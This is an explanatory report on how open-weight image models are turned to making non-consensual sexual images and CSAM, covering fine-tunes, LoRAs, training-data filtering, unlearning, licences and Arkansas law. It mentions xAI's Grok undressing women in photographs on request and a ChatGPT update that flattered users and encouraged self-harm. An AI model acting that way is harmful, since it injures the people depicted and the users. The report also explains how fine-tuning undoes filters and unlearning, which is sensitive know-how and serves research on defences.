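# How open image models reach abusers through fine-tunes, model-sharing sites and apps

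## How an open image model gets from its developer to a user

An open image model is a program for making pictures that its developer has put online for anyone to download, run and alter. People use such models for illustration, advertising and animation, among other things. Some use them to make sexual images of people, overwhelmingly women and girls, without their consent. Many of these users have only used a version that a stranger modified, or a website or phone app whose operator runs a model on the photographs they upload.

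### What a developer publishes

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. The best-known ones are diffusion models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) outlines how they work. During training, software adds random noise to a very large number of captioned pictures and adjusts the model until it can remove the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. The same process can redraw one part of an existing photograph and leave the rest unchanged.

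Training a model produces a long list of numbers, called weights, that hold everything the model has learned. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send in prompts. If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone with a suitable computer can run the model at home. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models released with their training data and code. The level that matters for the abuse of image models is the one at which anyone can download the weights.

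### From face-swaps to Stable Diffusion

Sexual fakes of real people are older than open image models. Photoshop users with enough time and practice were pasting faces onto other bodies long before 2017, when Reddit users began to post nude images of famous women that they had made with face-swap software. Their forum had more than 90,000 subscribers (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*), and Reddit banned it in February 2018. Face-swapping took technical skill. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes a period in which a small number of skilled producers made the fakes and mostly targeted female celebrities. There were also simple tools, such as a 2019 undressing app with over 95,000 active users, but that app could not produce images of men because its maker had trained it only on images of women.

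In April 2022 OpenAI launched DALL-E 2, which could make nearly photographic images from a plain sentence, but did not release the model's weights. The company reported that it had filtered sexual pictures out of the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names, checked the output, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some sexual content past these measures, but Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that they know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people.

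On 22 August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion. A week later, in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) described the crucial difference from DALL-E as "they released the whole thing." According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the model was a single file of a few gigabytes and needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which an ordinary gaming computer had.

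The model alone was not yet a convenient tool for abuse, and early misuse mostly produced images of celebrities. DreamBooth, a method for teaching a model a new subject from a handful of pictures, appeared in September 2022 and let people make images of private individuals too. Volunteers added versions of the model trained on sexual images, as well as interfaces that required no programming. Kamachee and colleagues regard this software, built by people outside Stability AI, as the last breakthrough before widespread misuse.

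### Why the developer cannot take it back

Stability AI included two safeguards. Its licence made users responsible for legal and ethical use, and the download came with a classifier that removed unwanted images by default. But a developer cannot in practice enforce a licence against someone working alone at home, and the classifier was separate software that users could switch off.

Any developer who publishes a model's weights can neither withdraw access nor monitor use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists these limits among five properties, taken from earlier work, that set open-weight models apart. The other three are that more people can get the models, users can customise them more deeply, and users can adapt and run them on their own machines. The developer's limits are tied to local use, since a model that runs on the user's own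 computer sends nothing back to the company that made it.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from language models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, then went back to the old version after learning that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but existing copies would keep working. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot undo an open release.

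Some measures can still help after a model's release. Bengio and colleagues judge that deleting a model from a hosting site puts a significant barrier in the way of many casual malicious users, though a motivated person can still find a copy elsewhere. The developer's choices before release, such as which pictures to leave out of the training data, also remain in place. The properties that help abusers also make open models valuable to everybody else. Researchers can inspect the models, small organisations can adapt them cheaply, and people with sensitive material can process it without sending it to a company.

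### Which sexual images are at issue

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a real person, authentic or synthetic, that are made or shared without that person's consent. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the forums where people trade tools for making synthetic NCII, excludes fakes of fictional characters. Ding and colleagues use the term more broadly to include threats to make or share such images.

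Legal definitions of NCII can be narrower than the researchers' definition. In the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the U.S. Congress made it a crime to publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person under certain conditions. For an adult, the person must not have consented to publication, and the publisher must have intended or caused harm. A reasonable person must also be unable to tell the forgery from an authentic picture. A crude fake that humiliates its victim may therefore fall outside the statute, even though it is NCII in the researchers' sense. An image that its maker never publishes also falls outside the statute. The Act treats consent to making an image as separate from consent to publishing it.

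Consent plays no part in defining child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because a child cannot give it, and many legal systems also cover images of children who do not exist. According to ECPAT's *Terminology Guidelines* (2025), the Budapest Convention of 2001 covers "realistic images representing a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct", while the Lanzarote Convention of 2007 lets states exempt the production and possession of images of a non-existent child. National laws differ, but the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, says in *Child sexual abuse material vs 'child porn'* that making, sharing or viewing it is a serious crime in most countries. The charity counts AI-generated images as CSAM. A synthetic sexual image of a real schoolgirl is both CSAM and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Specialists avoid the older phrase "child pornography",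 which can suggest that the child took part willingly.

Neither category includes the large amount of sexual content that is lawful in many countries, such as generated pictures of adults who do not exist or who consented. Model-sharing sites label all of it NSFW, "not safe for work". The label complicates efforts to measure abuse because it is easier to count than NCII. Kamachee and colleagues, for instance, count NSFW models and videos and assume that these are an informative proxy for NCII. That may well be right for comparing two models, but the counts can't be used to estimate how many abusive images exist.

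### The chain, and two people who use it

In the supply chain Kamachee and colleagues describe, a developer publishes a base model, the general-purpose model in its original form, and a model-sharing site such as Civitai or Hugging Face hosts it. Modifiers download it, train it further on a smaller set of pictures, and upload the result, known as a fine-tune. Other people then download the fine-tune and modify it again. Some fine-tunes are checkpoints, which are complete files of weights. Many are LoRAs, small add-on files that work only with a base model. Some users run these files themselves. Others use app wrappers, which are websites, chat bots and mobile apps that run a model behind a simple interface. An app wrapper that turns a photo of a clothed person into a sexual image is called an undressing service, or nudifier.

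Ding and colleagues used more than a hundred sources to build a wider map with 11 categories of technology. It also includes the businesses around the models: app stores, advertising platforms, search engines, cloud hosts and payment processors.

Two invented users show how different the routes from developer to user can be. Adam wants sexual images of an actress. He downloads a base model and a LoRA that a stranger trained on her photographs, and runs both on his own computer. Ben wants a sexual image of a colleague. He sees an advertisement for an undressing app, installs it, uploads a picture from her social media page and pays by card.

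| Link | Its part in the chain | Adam | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the base model and publishes its weights | Runs the model out of the developer's sight | May be using the model through the app, without knowing it |
| Model-sharing site | Hosts models and add-ons | Downloads both files there | No contact, though the app's operator may have used one |
| Modifier | Trains and uploads fine-tunes | Uses a stranger's LoRA | No contact, though the app may run a fine-tune |
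| App wrapper | Runs a model for its users | No contact | Uploads the photograph |
| App store or advertiser | Brings customers to the app | No contact | Finds and installs the app |
| Payment processor | Moves the money | No contact | Pays for the image |

Adam needs a capable computer and some patience. No company has any part in what he does once his download finishes, so a site that wants to stop him must act before then. Ben needs a photograph and a few minutes, but he depends on several businesses every time he uses the app, and any of them could refuse to serve him or the operator. The model's developer is not one of those businesses. Neither Ben nor an outside observer can easily tell which model the app runs, or whether that model is open.

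Some people don't use the software themselves. On the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied in early 2026, anonymous users posted photographs and asked others to do the work. A small group of active producers did it, one of whom made 780 items. Asking is as easy as using Ben's app, but it still depends on somebody like Adam.

Kamachee and colleagues call developers and model-sharing sites the critical bottlenecks because there are few of them and a great many apps and users. Their small number is a reason to look at them first, but it does not show how much abuse would stop if they acted, which depends on how easily people could share and get models another way.

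### Where misuse happens

There is good support for the claim that people who modify open image models and build apps with them contribute to misuse, but the original developers' choices also appear to matter. Kamachee and colleagues write that fine-tuned derivatives, "rather than the original models themselves", are a major contributor to misuse. They also write that a small number of models "principally enabled" the harm, and that the developers of these models had trained them on web data containing pornography and then released them openly with weak safeguards.

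The two findings are compatible, because "downstream" runs together three things that can happen at different links.

- **Where does the capability come from?** A model has to be able to produce a convincing naked body before anyone can misuse it in this way. The base model may have learned that from its training data, or a modifier may have added it later. If modifiers can supply it cheaply, a careful developer achieves less.
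- **Where does someone aim it at a particular person?** For Adam it happened when a stranger trained a LoRA on an actress. For Ben it happened when he uploaded the photograph. A base model may also have learned a celebrity's face in its original training, and then nobody further along has to do anything.
- **Where does it become easy enough for many people to use?** Stable Diffusion already ran on a home computer in August 2022, but most people will never install such a thing, and the apps, advertisements and card payments exist for them.

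Ease of use probably affects who the victims are as well as how many there are. Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the abusive items on the 4chan board showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Part of the increase must come from the choice of site, since the forum they use as their main comparison allowed only celebrity targets. But it is plausible that easier tools also contributed, because few people will learn face-swapping to humiliate a colleague, and an app doesn't require them to learn it.

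With a closed model, the answer to all three questions can be the same company. In late December 2025, users of X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs, and it produced thousands of sexualised images. xAI had trained the model, ran the chatbot that accepted the photographs, and offered the feature inside a social network people already used. With an open model, the answers can be a developer in one country, an anonymous modifier in another and an app operator in a third.

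## What the developer of the base model can prevent

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can choose what the model learns to generate and alter the weights to suppress something it has already learned. The developer can also include a filter, release the model in stages or attach a licence. Every copy of the file contains the changes to the weights, but a filter works only if the person who has the file leaves it on, and a licence works only if that person complies with it.

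### Sexual and abusive images in the training data

Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of captioned pictures from the web. The collection contained a good deal of pornography and some CSAM, although LAION, which built it, had tried to keep illegal images out. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports that LAION checked pictures against hashes (digital fingerprints) of known abuse images and searched for keywords. LAION also scored pictures by how likely they were to be NSFW, and later developers could use these scores to filter them.

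A hash can only match a picture that somebody has already found and listed. LAION released the collection in March 2022, and in December 2023 the researcher David Thiel reported that it contained CSAM. LAION published a cleaned version in August 2024. By then, as Kamachee and colleagues recount, developers had used the original widely, and the cleaning did not change the models they had already trained on it.

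Removing the abuse images from the training data would not have been enough. An image model can combine things it has only seen separately, so a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce CSAM without having seen any. It may likewise be able to combine a clothed actress with a stranger's naked body. The developer therefore has to leave out one of the kinds of picture that the model would combine. Creţu and colleagues mention an extreme case, in which Alex Nichol and colleagues trained a model on pictures without people. Nichol's team could not get it to draw a person, but such a model is useless for most of what people want from an image generator. Removing sexual pictures is less drastic and, unlike removing pictures of children, could help adult victims.

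### What happened when Stability AI filtered

In November 2022, three months after the first release, Stability AI published Stable Diffusion 2.0. This time it had used LAION's NSFW scores to leave adult pictures out of the training data. SDXL followed in July 2023, and its technical report gave no details about sexual content in the training data. Kamachee and colleagues counted the models on Civitai that people had built on each generation. The last column of the table below is calculated from the two columns before it.

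| Base model | NSFW-tagged models | Ratio of NSFW to SFW models | Implied number of SFW models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x (filtered) | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 |

The number of NSFW models fell about 200-fold from 1.x to 2.x, mostly because people built far fewer models of any kind on 2.x. The number of SFW ("safe for work") models fell by a factor of about 80, and the ratio of NSFW to SFW models fell from 0.49 to 0.20, a factor of about 2.5. The 200-fold fall is the product of these two factors, so it is weaker evidence for filtering than it appears.

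Some users thought the filter also drove people away from version 2.0. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit comment that it was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content". If the people who modified the model most left for that reason, others may have followed, since people tend to choose models that already have many add-ons. Filtering could also have made the model worse at drawing bodies, including clothed ones.

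There is only weak evidence for the simpler explanation that 2.x was a bad model, at least for ordinary pictures. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of images, version 2.1 scored 548 in September 2026 and version 1.5 scored 455. On the usual Elo formula, 2.1 would win about 63% of direct comparisons. The votes are inconclusive because they compare the models as their developers released them, and by late 2022 hobbyists were already using 1.x with their own modifications.

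In version 2.x, Stability AI also changed the text encoder, the part of the model that turns the prompt into numbers, and used higher-resolution images. Users complained that the new version was poor at celebrities and artists' styles as well as nudity. Those who mostly wanted pictures in a particular artist's style therefore had a reason to stay with 1.x that was unrelated to the NSFW filter. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that architecture changes or community preferences may have contributed.

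The filter probably accounts for a good part of the decline, but the factor of 200 does not measure its effect. Even the factor of 2.5 is an imperfect measure of the filter's effect on the model, because people who wanted sexual images could keep using 1.x, which was still online. Their absence from 2.x would lower the ratio whether or not 2.x was hard to retrain.

With SDXL, the number of SFW models rose about 30-fold compared with 2.x, and the ratio rose to 0.69, above its level for 1.x. Kamachee and colleagues infer that Stability AI had gone back to training on sexual images after the backlash. That would fit the counts well, but SDXL was also a better model, with a score of 677 on the same leaderboard, and would have attracted users in any case. The episode does show that the demand persisted. When Stability AI filtered its training data, it lost most of its modifiers to its own earlier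 model, which gave it a commercial reason not to filter the data for the next one.

Wan 2.x, a family of open video models from Alibaba, makes it hard to generalise from Stable Diffusion 2.x. Alibaba reported that it had computed NSFW scores for all the training data and filtered out inappropriate content, yet Wan leads the open video models in NSFW use. The report describes the filter in one sentence, and Alibaba did not answer when Kamachee and colleagues asked for more detail. The threshold may have been so loose that a lot of sexual material got through, or the filter may have worked and modifiers then put back what it had removed, because Wan was good enough to justify the effort. Nobody can tell which without the details of the filter.

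### How much work a filter makes for a determined user

Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and All Tech Is Human recommend filtering children out of any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow the two organisations' recommendations. Creţu and colleagues write that nobody had checked whether this filtering works. They trained their own models from scratch, with and without pictures of children, to test how hard it is for one person to get round the filter, since counts of uploads don't measure this.

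The paper measures difficulty by the time an attacker needs. If a single attempt produces the unwanted image with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*, and *Q* is the smallest *n* for which this reaches 95%. If modifying the model takes time *t*₁, and making and checking one image takes *t*₂, the attacker needs about *t*₁ + *t*₂ × *Q*. The developer wants this to be longer than anyone would spend, and the paper suggests 20 years as a possible target. The developer of a closed model can aim for a very large *Q*. For an open model, *t*₁ must also be large, ideally close to the time it takes to train a model from scratch, because otherwise the attacker will modify the model first.

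The filter was imperfect from the start. Creţu and colleagues tried more than 20 automated ways of finding children in captioned pictures. The best found 93.9% of the pictures with children in one dataset, but it also flagged 35% of the pictures without any. In a collection of billions, a detector that good would still miss millions of pictures of children.

For legal and ethical reasons the researchers could not try to generate CSAM, so they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. With the filtered models, *Q* was between 7 and 12, depending on the dataset and the prompting method, so between a fifth and two-fifths of single attempts succeeded. The filter did make the children look older. Human raters judged them to be about 15 on average, compared with seven or eight for the unfiltered models. A short fine-tune on ordinary pictures of children then removed most of the difference.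 One filtered model needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, the other needed no more, and the gap in apparent age shrank to about three years. When the researchers taught the models to draw a particular child, filtering made no significant difference.

A second experiment, with a cartoon character, shows that a better detector would not have solved the problem. The Pokémon Sprigatito first appeared in November 2022, after Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the training data contained no pictures of it, just as if a perfect filter had removed them. None of the prompts the researchers tried produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of Sprigatito, 87 out of 100 images it generated showed the character wearing glasses.

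Filtering also made the models worse for legitimate uses. One filtered model was worse at generating images of playgrounds, presumably because most pictures of playgrounds with people in them include children. Prompts for "woman" and "mother" became less likely to produce young women.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filtering gives "no protection to open-weight models". Kamachee and colleagues cite that study but still recommend filtering sexual images, because it forces someone to fine-tune the model before anyone can misuse it. They disagree mainly about which users to consider, not about the facts. The attacker in Creţu's study is willing to fine-tune, so the filter delays them only slightly, but most people in the chain are unwilling to do that work. Adam, the invented user who wants pictures of an actress, only downloads what others have made.

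Only one person has to restore the capability that a filter removed, and then anyone who can find the fine-tuned model can use it. How much a filter achieves therefore depends on whether sharing sites host the fine-tunes that undo it. Filtering might work better than the experiments by Creţu and colleagues suggest, because they removed images of children from the training data but left images of glasses in. A developer that removes most sexual images and most images of children leaves an attacker with two things to restore, and the experiments don't show how much harder that would be.

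### Filters that come with the model

A safety filter inspects the prompt, the finished picture or both, and blocks what it recognises as forbidden. When the developer runs the model on its own servers, users can't disable the filter and can only try to word a request so that it gets through. When the filter is a separate program, like Stable Diffusion's classifier, anyone who downloads the model can switch it off. Researchers also found prompts that got past that classifier while it was on.

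Such a filter still prevents accidents, and it gives an honest business that builds on the model moderation it would otherwise have to buy or write. It does not stop an undressing service, whose operator has good reason to remove it.

Ideogram 4.0, released in June 2026 and among the highest-ranked open image models that September, has more than one safeguard. Ideogram's *Safety* describes filtering training images for several categories of NSFW content. When someone runs the published code, an outside moderation service called Hive checks each prompt and picture, according to i-SCOOP, and anyone who redistributes the model must use filtering at least as strong. The weights themselves also contain a filter. ComfyUI, a widely used program for running image models, told its users that it could not adjust or disable this filter.

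A safeguard inside the weights is harder to remove than a separate program, though fine-tuning changes the weights and could weaken it. It can also block harmless requests, which gives ordinary users an innocent reason to look for a version without the filter. Soon after the release, users complained on a Hugging Face forum in a thread titled *the pormpt "Photo of woman lying om grass" gets blocked*. One participant doubted that a safety filter was responsible and thought the model was just failing.

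### Unlearning, and making it last

Unlearning means training a finished model to lose a particular ability. In one method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the developer names a concept in words and adjusts the weights until the model no longer produces it. Unlike filtering, this doesn't require retraining the model from scratch. But the model's inner layers may retain much of the information about the concept, and then a little fine-tuning is enough to bring it back. In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) used ESD to erase Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned the model on imitation Van Goghs and found that the style was back after 100 training steps.

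An earlier method, IMMA, tries to make the model a bad starting point for such fine-tuning. During training, it simulates the fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the fine-tuning works poorly. In Abdalla and colleagues' tests, this stopped the concept from returning, but it also damaged the model's ability to draw and learn harmless things, and a developer could hardly accept that damage.

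GIFT is their attempt to get the resistance without the damage. The training alternates between two tasks. In one, the model practises on safe pictures in the normal way, so that it keeps its general ability. In the other, the training minimises

L_immunize = L_max + β × L_noise

on examples of the unwanted concept. L_max is the model's usual training error with the sign reversed, so that minimising it makes the model worse at removing noise from these pictures. L_noise pushes the activity in the model's intermediate layers, when it processes such a picture, towards random noise. The number β sets the balance between the two.

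The noise term is there because of the data processing inequality, a result in information theory. A model's output can't contain more information about an input than its intermediate layers do. A method that only spoils the output may leave that information in the layers, where fine-tuning can recover it. If the layers contain none, the attacker has to teach the model the concept from scratch.

In the test on sexual images, Abdalla and colleagues split 40 pictures between the defence and the attack. After 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps of fine-tuning, the protected model still produced noise or failed pictures, but it could learn a harmless subject. It only partly resisted learning artists' styles. From about step 600 it began to reproduce individual training pictures, though it could not apply the style to a new subject such as a cat.

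These are good results for a method that does the model little harm, but 2,500 steps take only about eight minutes at the speed at which Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned their own models. An attacker with more pictures and a whole afternoon would be a harder test. Abdalla and colleagues protected against one concept at a time, and they write that later techniques could get round the method.

Research since then has not settled the question. Kamachee and colleagues list several other methods designed to resist relearning, but also several studies in which adversarial prompts or brief fine-tuning revived what a model had supposedly unlearned. Abdalla and Sarah Adel Bargal, who both worked on GIFT, also worked on the study of child filtering, which sets the standard that changing an open model should take about as much effort as training a new one. A defence that holds for 2,500 steps falls far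 short of that standard.

### Staged release and licences

A developer can also let people use a model on its servers before publishing the weights. While it still controls every copy, it can see what people try to do with the model and fix the problems it finds, for instance by unlearning. Stability AI ran a beta test before releasing the first Stable Diffusion, but reports of the test don't mention any attempt to probe the model for NCII, so the company would have learned little about this risk from it.

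Several companies now withhold model weights for a time or altogether, though perhaps for commercial reasons. The Decoder reported that Alibaba first offered Qwen-Image-2.0 through an invitation-only service and a free demonstration, without publishing the weights. By September 2026, Alibaba had published weights for the later version 2.1. According to VentureBeat, the German company Black Forest Labs offers the strongest versions of its FLUX.2 model only as a hosted service but publishes the weights of FLUX.2 [dev]. Withholding weights protects against abuse only until the company chooses to publish them.

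Licences vary a great deal. Black Forest Labs requires users to share contact details and accept a non-commercial licence and a list of forbidden uses before downloading FLUX.2 [dev], according to its download page, *FLUX.2-dev*. Alibaba published the first Qwen-Image under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone modify the model and sell services built on it if they give credit and include the licence text.

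A licence won't stop Adam, but it may be more useful against a business. The operator of the app that Ben uses to make a fake nude of a colleague takes card payments and needs a web host. A developer can tell the host that the operator is breaking the licence terms. Black Forest Labs reports that it sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models. To do this, the company has to find out which model an app runs, and the operator has no reason to reveal that.

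### What developers say they have done

Kamachee and colleagues looked for these measures in the technical reports and licences of ten open video models, each with more than 10,000 downloads on Hugging Face in the month before October 2025. They also wrote to the developers and got one brief reply, from the makers of CogVideoX.

| Measure | Models, out of ten | What the developers disclosed |
|---|---|---|
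| Filtering sexual images from the training data | 2 | One sentence for Wan 2.x; an unspecified procedure for CogVideoX, by email |
| Unlearning or resistance to tampering | 0 | Nothing |
| Testing for sexual content | 2 | Deliberate attempts to elicit it from Cosmos; an unspecified procedure for CogVideoX, by email |
| Staged release | 0 | Nothing |
| Licence terms on NCII | 5 | Between one sentence and two sections |

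The developers of three of the models (LTX-Video, SeedVR2 and Mochi 1) mentioned none of the five measures. No developer reported testing how its model behaves after fine-tuning, although fine-tunes are a major contributor to the abuse. Developers may have taken measures they didn't write about, and Kamachee and colleagues read only what was available in English. Licence terms against NCII were the measure developers mentioned most often, and the one that takes the least effort. It is hard to see any benefit from them in these data, because Stable Video Diffusion and HunyuanVideo both had such terms and are both on the researchers' list of models used disproportionately for NSFW video.

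Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), about the FLUX.2 models, is the fullest account of safeguards from any developer of an open image model. The company writes that it filtered nudity and pornography from the training data, removed known CSAM with the help of the Internet Watch Foundation, and then fine-tuned the models in several rounds to suppress abusive results from both text prompts and uploaded photographs. The uploads matter because FLUX.2 can edit pictures. If an editing model complies, someone can ask it to undress the person in a photograph without needing a LoRA of the victim.

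Before release, Black Forest Labs paid a firm called Cinder to attack the models with nearly 4,000 prompts, including requests to undress people and to make them look younger. The later rounds of training had cut successful attacks by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. The released models failed less than a tenth as often as other popular open models, including ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

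This is good evidence that a developer can make an unmodified open model much less likely to produce NCII without giving up quality. FLUX.2 [dev] was still among the highest-ranked open models in September 2026. However, the company compares each model with the worst one in the test and does not give the share of attacks that succeeded, so readers can't work out how often FLUX.2 still fails. The company also commissioned the test and chose what to publish.

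Black Forest Labs acknowledges a more serious gap, which is that the test did not cover fine-tuning or LoRAs. The company expects its safeguards to increase the skill, data and computing power that an attacker needs. That may be right, but Creţu and colleagues' results are a reason to measure it. FLUX.2 is also no longer the company's newest model. Black Forest Labs (2026) states in a summary of training data that it put FLUX 3 on the European market on 16 July 2026.

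### Arkansas makes missing safeguards a reason to sue

A developer that filters its data loses users, as Stability AI seems to have found, but if it doesn't filter, the burden falls on the people in the pictures. The Arkansas General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Deepfake Visual Material of a Sexual Nature* (2025), known as Act 827, shifts some of that burden. The act, which became law on 17 April 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly create or distribute a realistic fake of an identifiable person, nude or in a sexual act, without that person's consent. Unlike the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, it also covers a user who makes such an image and never publishes it.

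The Act also lets the state's Attorney General sue "a provider or developer of image generation technology" that someone used to make an illegal image. The Attorney General can sue only if a prompt-based system generated the image substantially or entirely and the provider or developer lacked "reasonable safeguards" against such images. Victims can also sue a provider or developer for damages, but the Act does not repeat the safeguards condition for their suits. On a literal reading, a victim could sue a developer that had taken every precaution.

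The Act does not define reasonable safeguards, so a court would have to decide what counts. If a filter that a stranger can undo in minutes is enough, most developers could comply easily. Otherwise, it is unclear whether any developer of an open model could. The Act also does not specify who the developer is when one company trained the base model, a hobbyist fine-tuned it and a third party built the app. And Ben, who uploads a photograph and presses a button, may not be using a "prompt-based" technology.

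A 2026 Utah bill takes a similar approach but protects companies more explicitly. It creates civil liability for fake intimate images and a safe harbour for generation services that have reasonable safeguards.

Developers need to be able to test any safeguards the law calls for, which is difficult for CSAM because producing the material is itself a crime. Arkansas addressed part of this problem in a separate law, Act 977, five days after Act 827. It bans possession of computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from real abuse, but exempts material that people view in good faith during AI safety evaluations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill to expand criminal offences*. The bill, Arkansas General Assembly's *HB1877* (2025), defines adversarial testing as work in a controlled environment and "in collaboration with an artificial intelligence developer". Outside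 researchers testing a published model without its developer's help might not meet that definition.

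## How a small fine-tune teaches a model a particular person

An image model can draw a woman with brown hair and glasses, but no description is exact enough to make it draw Ben's colleague. That takes photographs of her. People have usually added a face to an open model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a set of pictures. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a user who fine-tunes a model on pictures of cows to get better images of livestock. Teaching it one particular cow is harder, because the model has to learn what distinguishes that cow without losing its ability to draw cows in general.

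### DreamBooth and the rare word

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to teach a model a particular subject from three to five pictures. The method captions every picture with a rare string of letters, written here as V, followed by an ordinary noun, such as "a V dog". The noun connects the pictures to what the model has already learned about dogs, such as how they sit and what they look like in snow. The model has almost no associations with the rare string, so training can link it to the features that distinguish this dog from others. A user can then ask for pictures of the V dog in places where it was never photographed, such as in front of the Acropolis.

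Training on so few pictures has side effects. The model may start to draw every dog like this one, or keep repeating the poses in the pictures. To prevent both, Ruiz and colleagues also train on pictures of dogs that the model itself generated beforehand. The training then minimises

L = L_subject + λ × L_class

where L_subject is the usual error on the new pictures, L_class is the error on the model's own dogs, and λ sets the balance. The base model supplies the poses, the lighting and the scenes, and the fine-tune supplies the difference between this dog and other dogs.

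Ruiz and colleagues tested DreamBooth on 21 objects and nine animals, but no people. Images from Stable Diffusion with DreamBooth scored 0.668 for similarity to the subject, compared with 0.774 for real photographs of the same subject. Textual Inversion, which learns a new word for the subject but leaves the model's weights unchanged, scored 0.569. Changing the weights helped, but Textual Inversion's score suggests that the unmodified model could already draw something fairly close to many of these subjects once it had a word for them.

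### LoRA stores only the correction

The original DreamBooth changes all the weights, so each new subject needs its own copy of the whole model. Hu, Shen and colleagues had already found a way around this problem for language models in *LoRA* (2021), and hobbyists and researchers later applied it to image models.

Much of an image model consists of matrices, which are tables of weights. A matrix W takes in a list of numbers x, which might represent a patch of the picture or a word of the prompt, and multiplication turns it into a new list, Wx. In FLUX.1, an open model from Black Forest Labs, these lists have 3,072 numbers, according to Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*. A matrix that turns one such list into another therefore has 3,072 × 3,072 = 9,437,184 weights. Full fine-tuning may change any of them. LoRA freezes W and trains a correction to add to it:

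W′ = W + (α/r)BA

A is a matrix with r rows and 3,072 columns, and B has 3,072 rows and r columns. With r = 16, each contains 49,152 numbers, so the fine-tune trains 98,304 numbers instead of 9,437,184, or about 1% as many.

The number r is the rank of the correction, here 16. A reduces a list x to 16 numbers, each measuring how strongly one pattern is present in x, and B turns those numbers into a change in the output. The correction can therefore react to only 16 patterns and change the output in only 16 independent directions, whereas a full fine-tune could use all 3,072. The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and dividing by r reduces the need to readjust the training when the rank changes. B starts as all zeros, so the model begins exactly as its developer released it.

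Hu and colleagues found that on two language tasks GPT-3 did about as well with even a rank of 1 as with a rank of 64. When they compared the correction with the original weights in one layer, they found that it mostly amplified features GPT-3 had already learned but made little use of, in one case by a factor of about 21. They did not expect a low rank to work for everything. A model learning a new language, for instance, would probably need a much larger change.

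A new face seems to need only a small LoRA. *Adapters as Data* (2026) analyses 64,974 LoRAs of rank 1, the lowest possible, each trained to reproduce a single synthetic face. For the FLUX.1 matrix above, rank 1 would mean 6,144 trained numbers. The base model was a hobbyist's version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 specialised in photographic portraits, so it had learned a great deal about faces before any LoRA was trained. Raising the rank improves the likeness only a little. In *Not All Layers Are Created Equal* (2026), a method that keeps ranks low produced SDXL files averaging 406 megabytes. Without that limit, the files grew to 2.7 gigabytes, but similarity to the subject rose only from 0.689 to 0.699, and the pictures matched the prompts slightly less well.

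### A file that people can share and combine

Someone who trains a LoRA only has to share A and B for each matrix they corrected. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, a LoRA of rank 32 takes up about 25 megabytes, while the full model takes up about 5 gigabytes (*What Lurks Within?*, 2025). A LoRA's size grows in proportion to its rank. *AuthenLoRA* (2025) reports 41 megabytes at rank 32 and 413 megabytes at rank 320 for its own LoRAs, and gives about 83 megabytes as typical for style LoRAs shared online. Newer base models are much larger. The main part of FLUX.1 has about 12 billion weights (*NanoFLUX*, 2026), which take up 24 gigabytes at two bytes each. Adam, who wants pictures of an actress, needs to download the base model only once, and can then add any number of people to it using little extra disk space for each.

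A LoRA modifies particular matrices in a model, so it is of little use with a model whose matrices are different. Uploaders therefore state which base model a file is for. This helps explain why users stayed with Stable Diffusion 1.x after Stability AI released a filtered successor, which would not have worked with their existing add-ons.

Corrections to the same matrix can be added together. *LoRAShield* (2025) describes how a user can load several LoRAs into one base model, perhaps one for an artistic style and one for a kind of lighting, and set the strength of each. Someone can likewise combine a LoRA of an actress, which its uploader may have offered for ordinary portraits, with a LoRA for a sexual act whose training pictures showed consenting adults. A site that reviews each file separately may find nothing wrong with either. A user can also add BA to W permanently and save the result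 as an ordinary checkpoint.

### Trigger words

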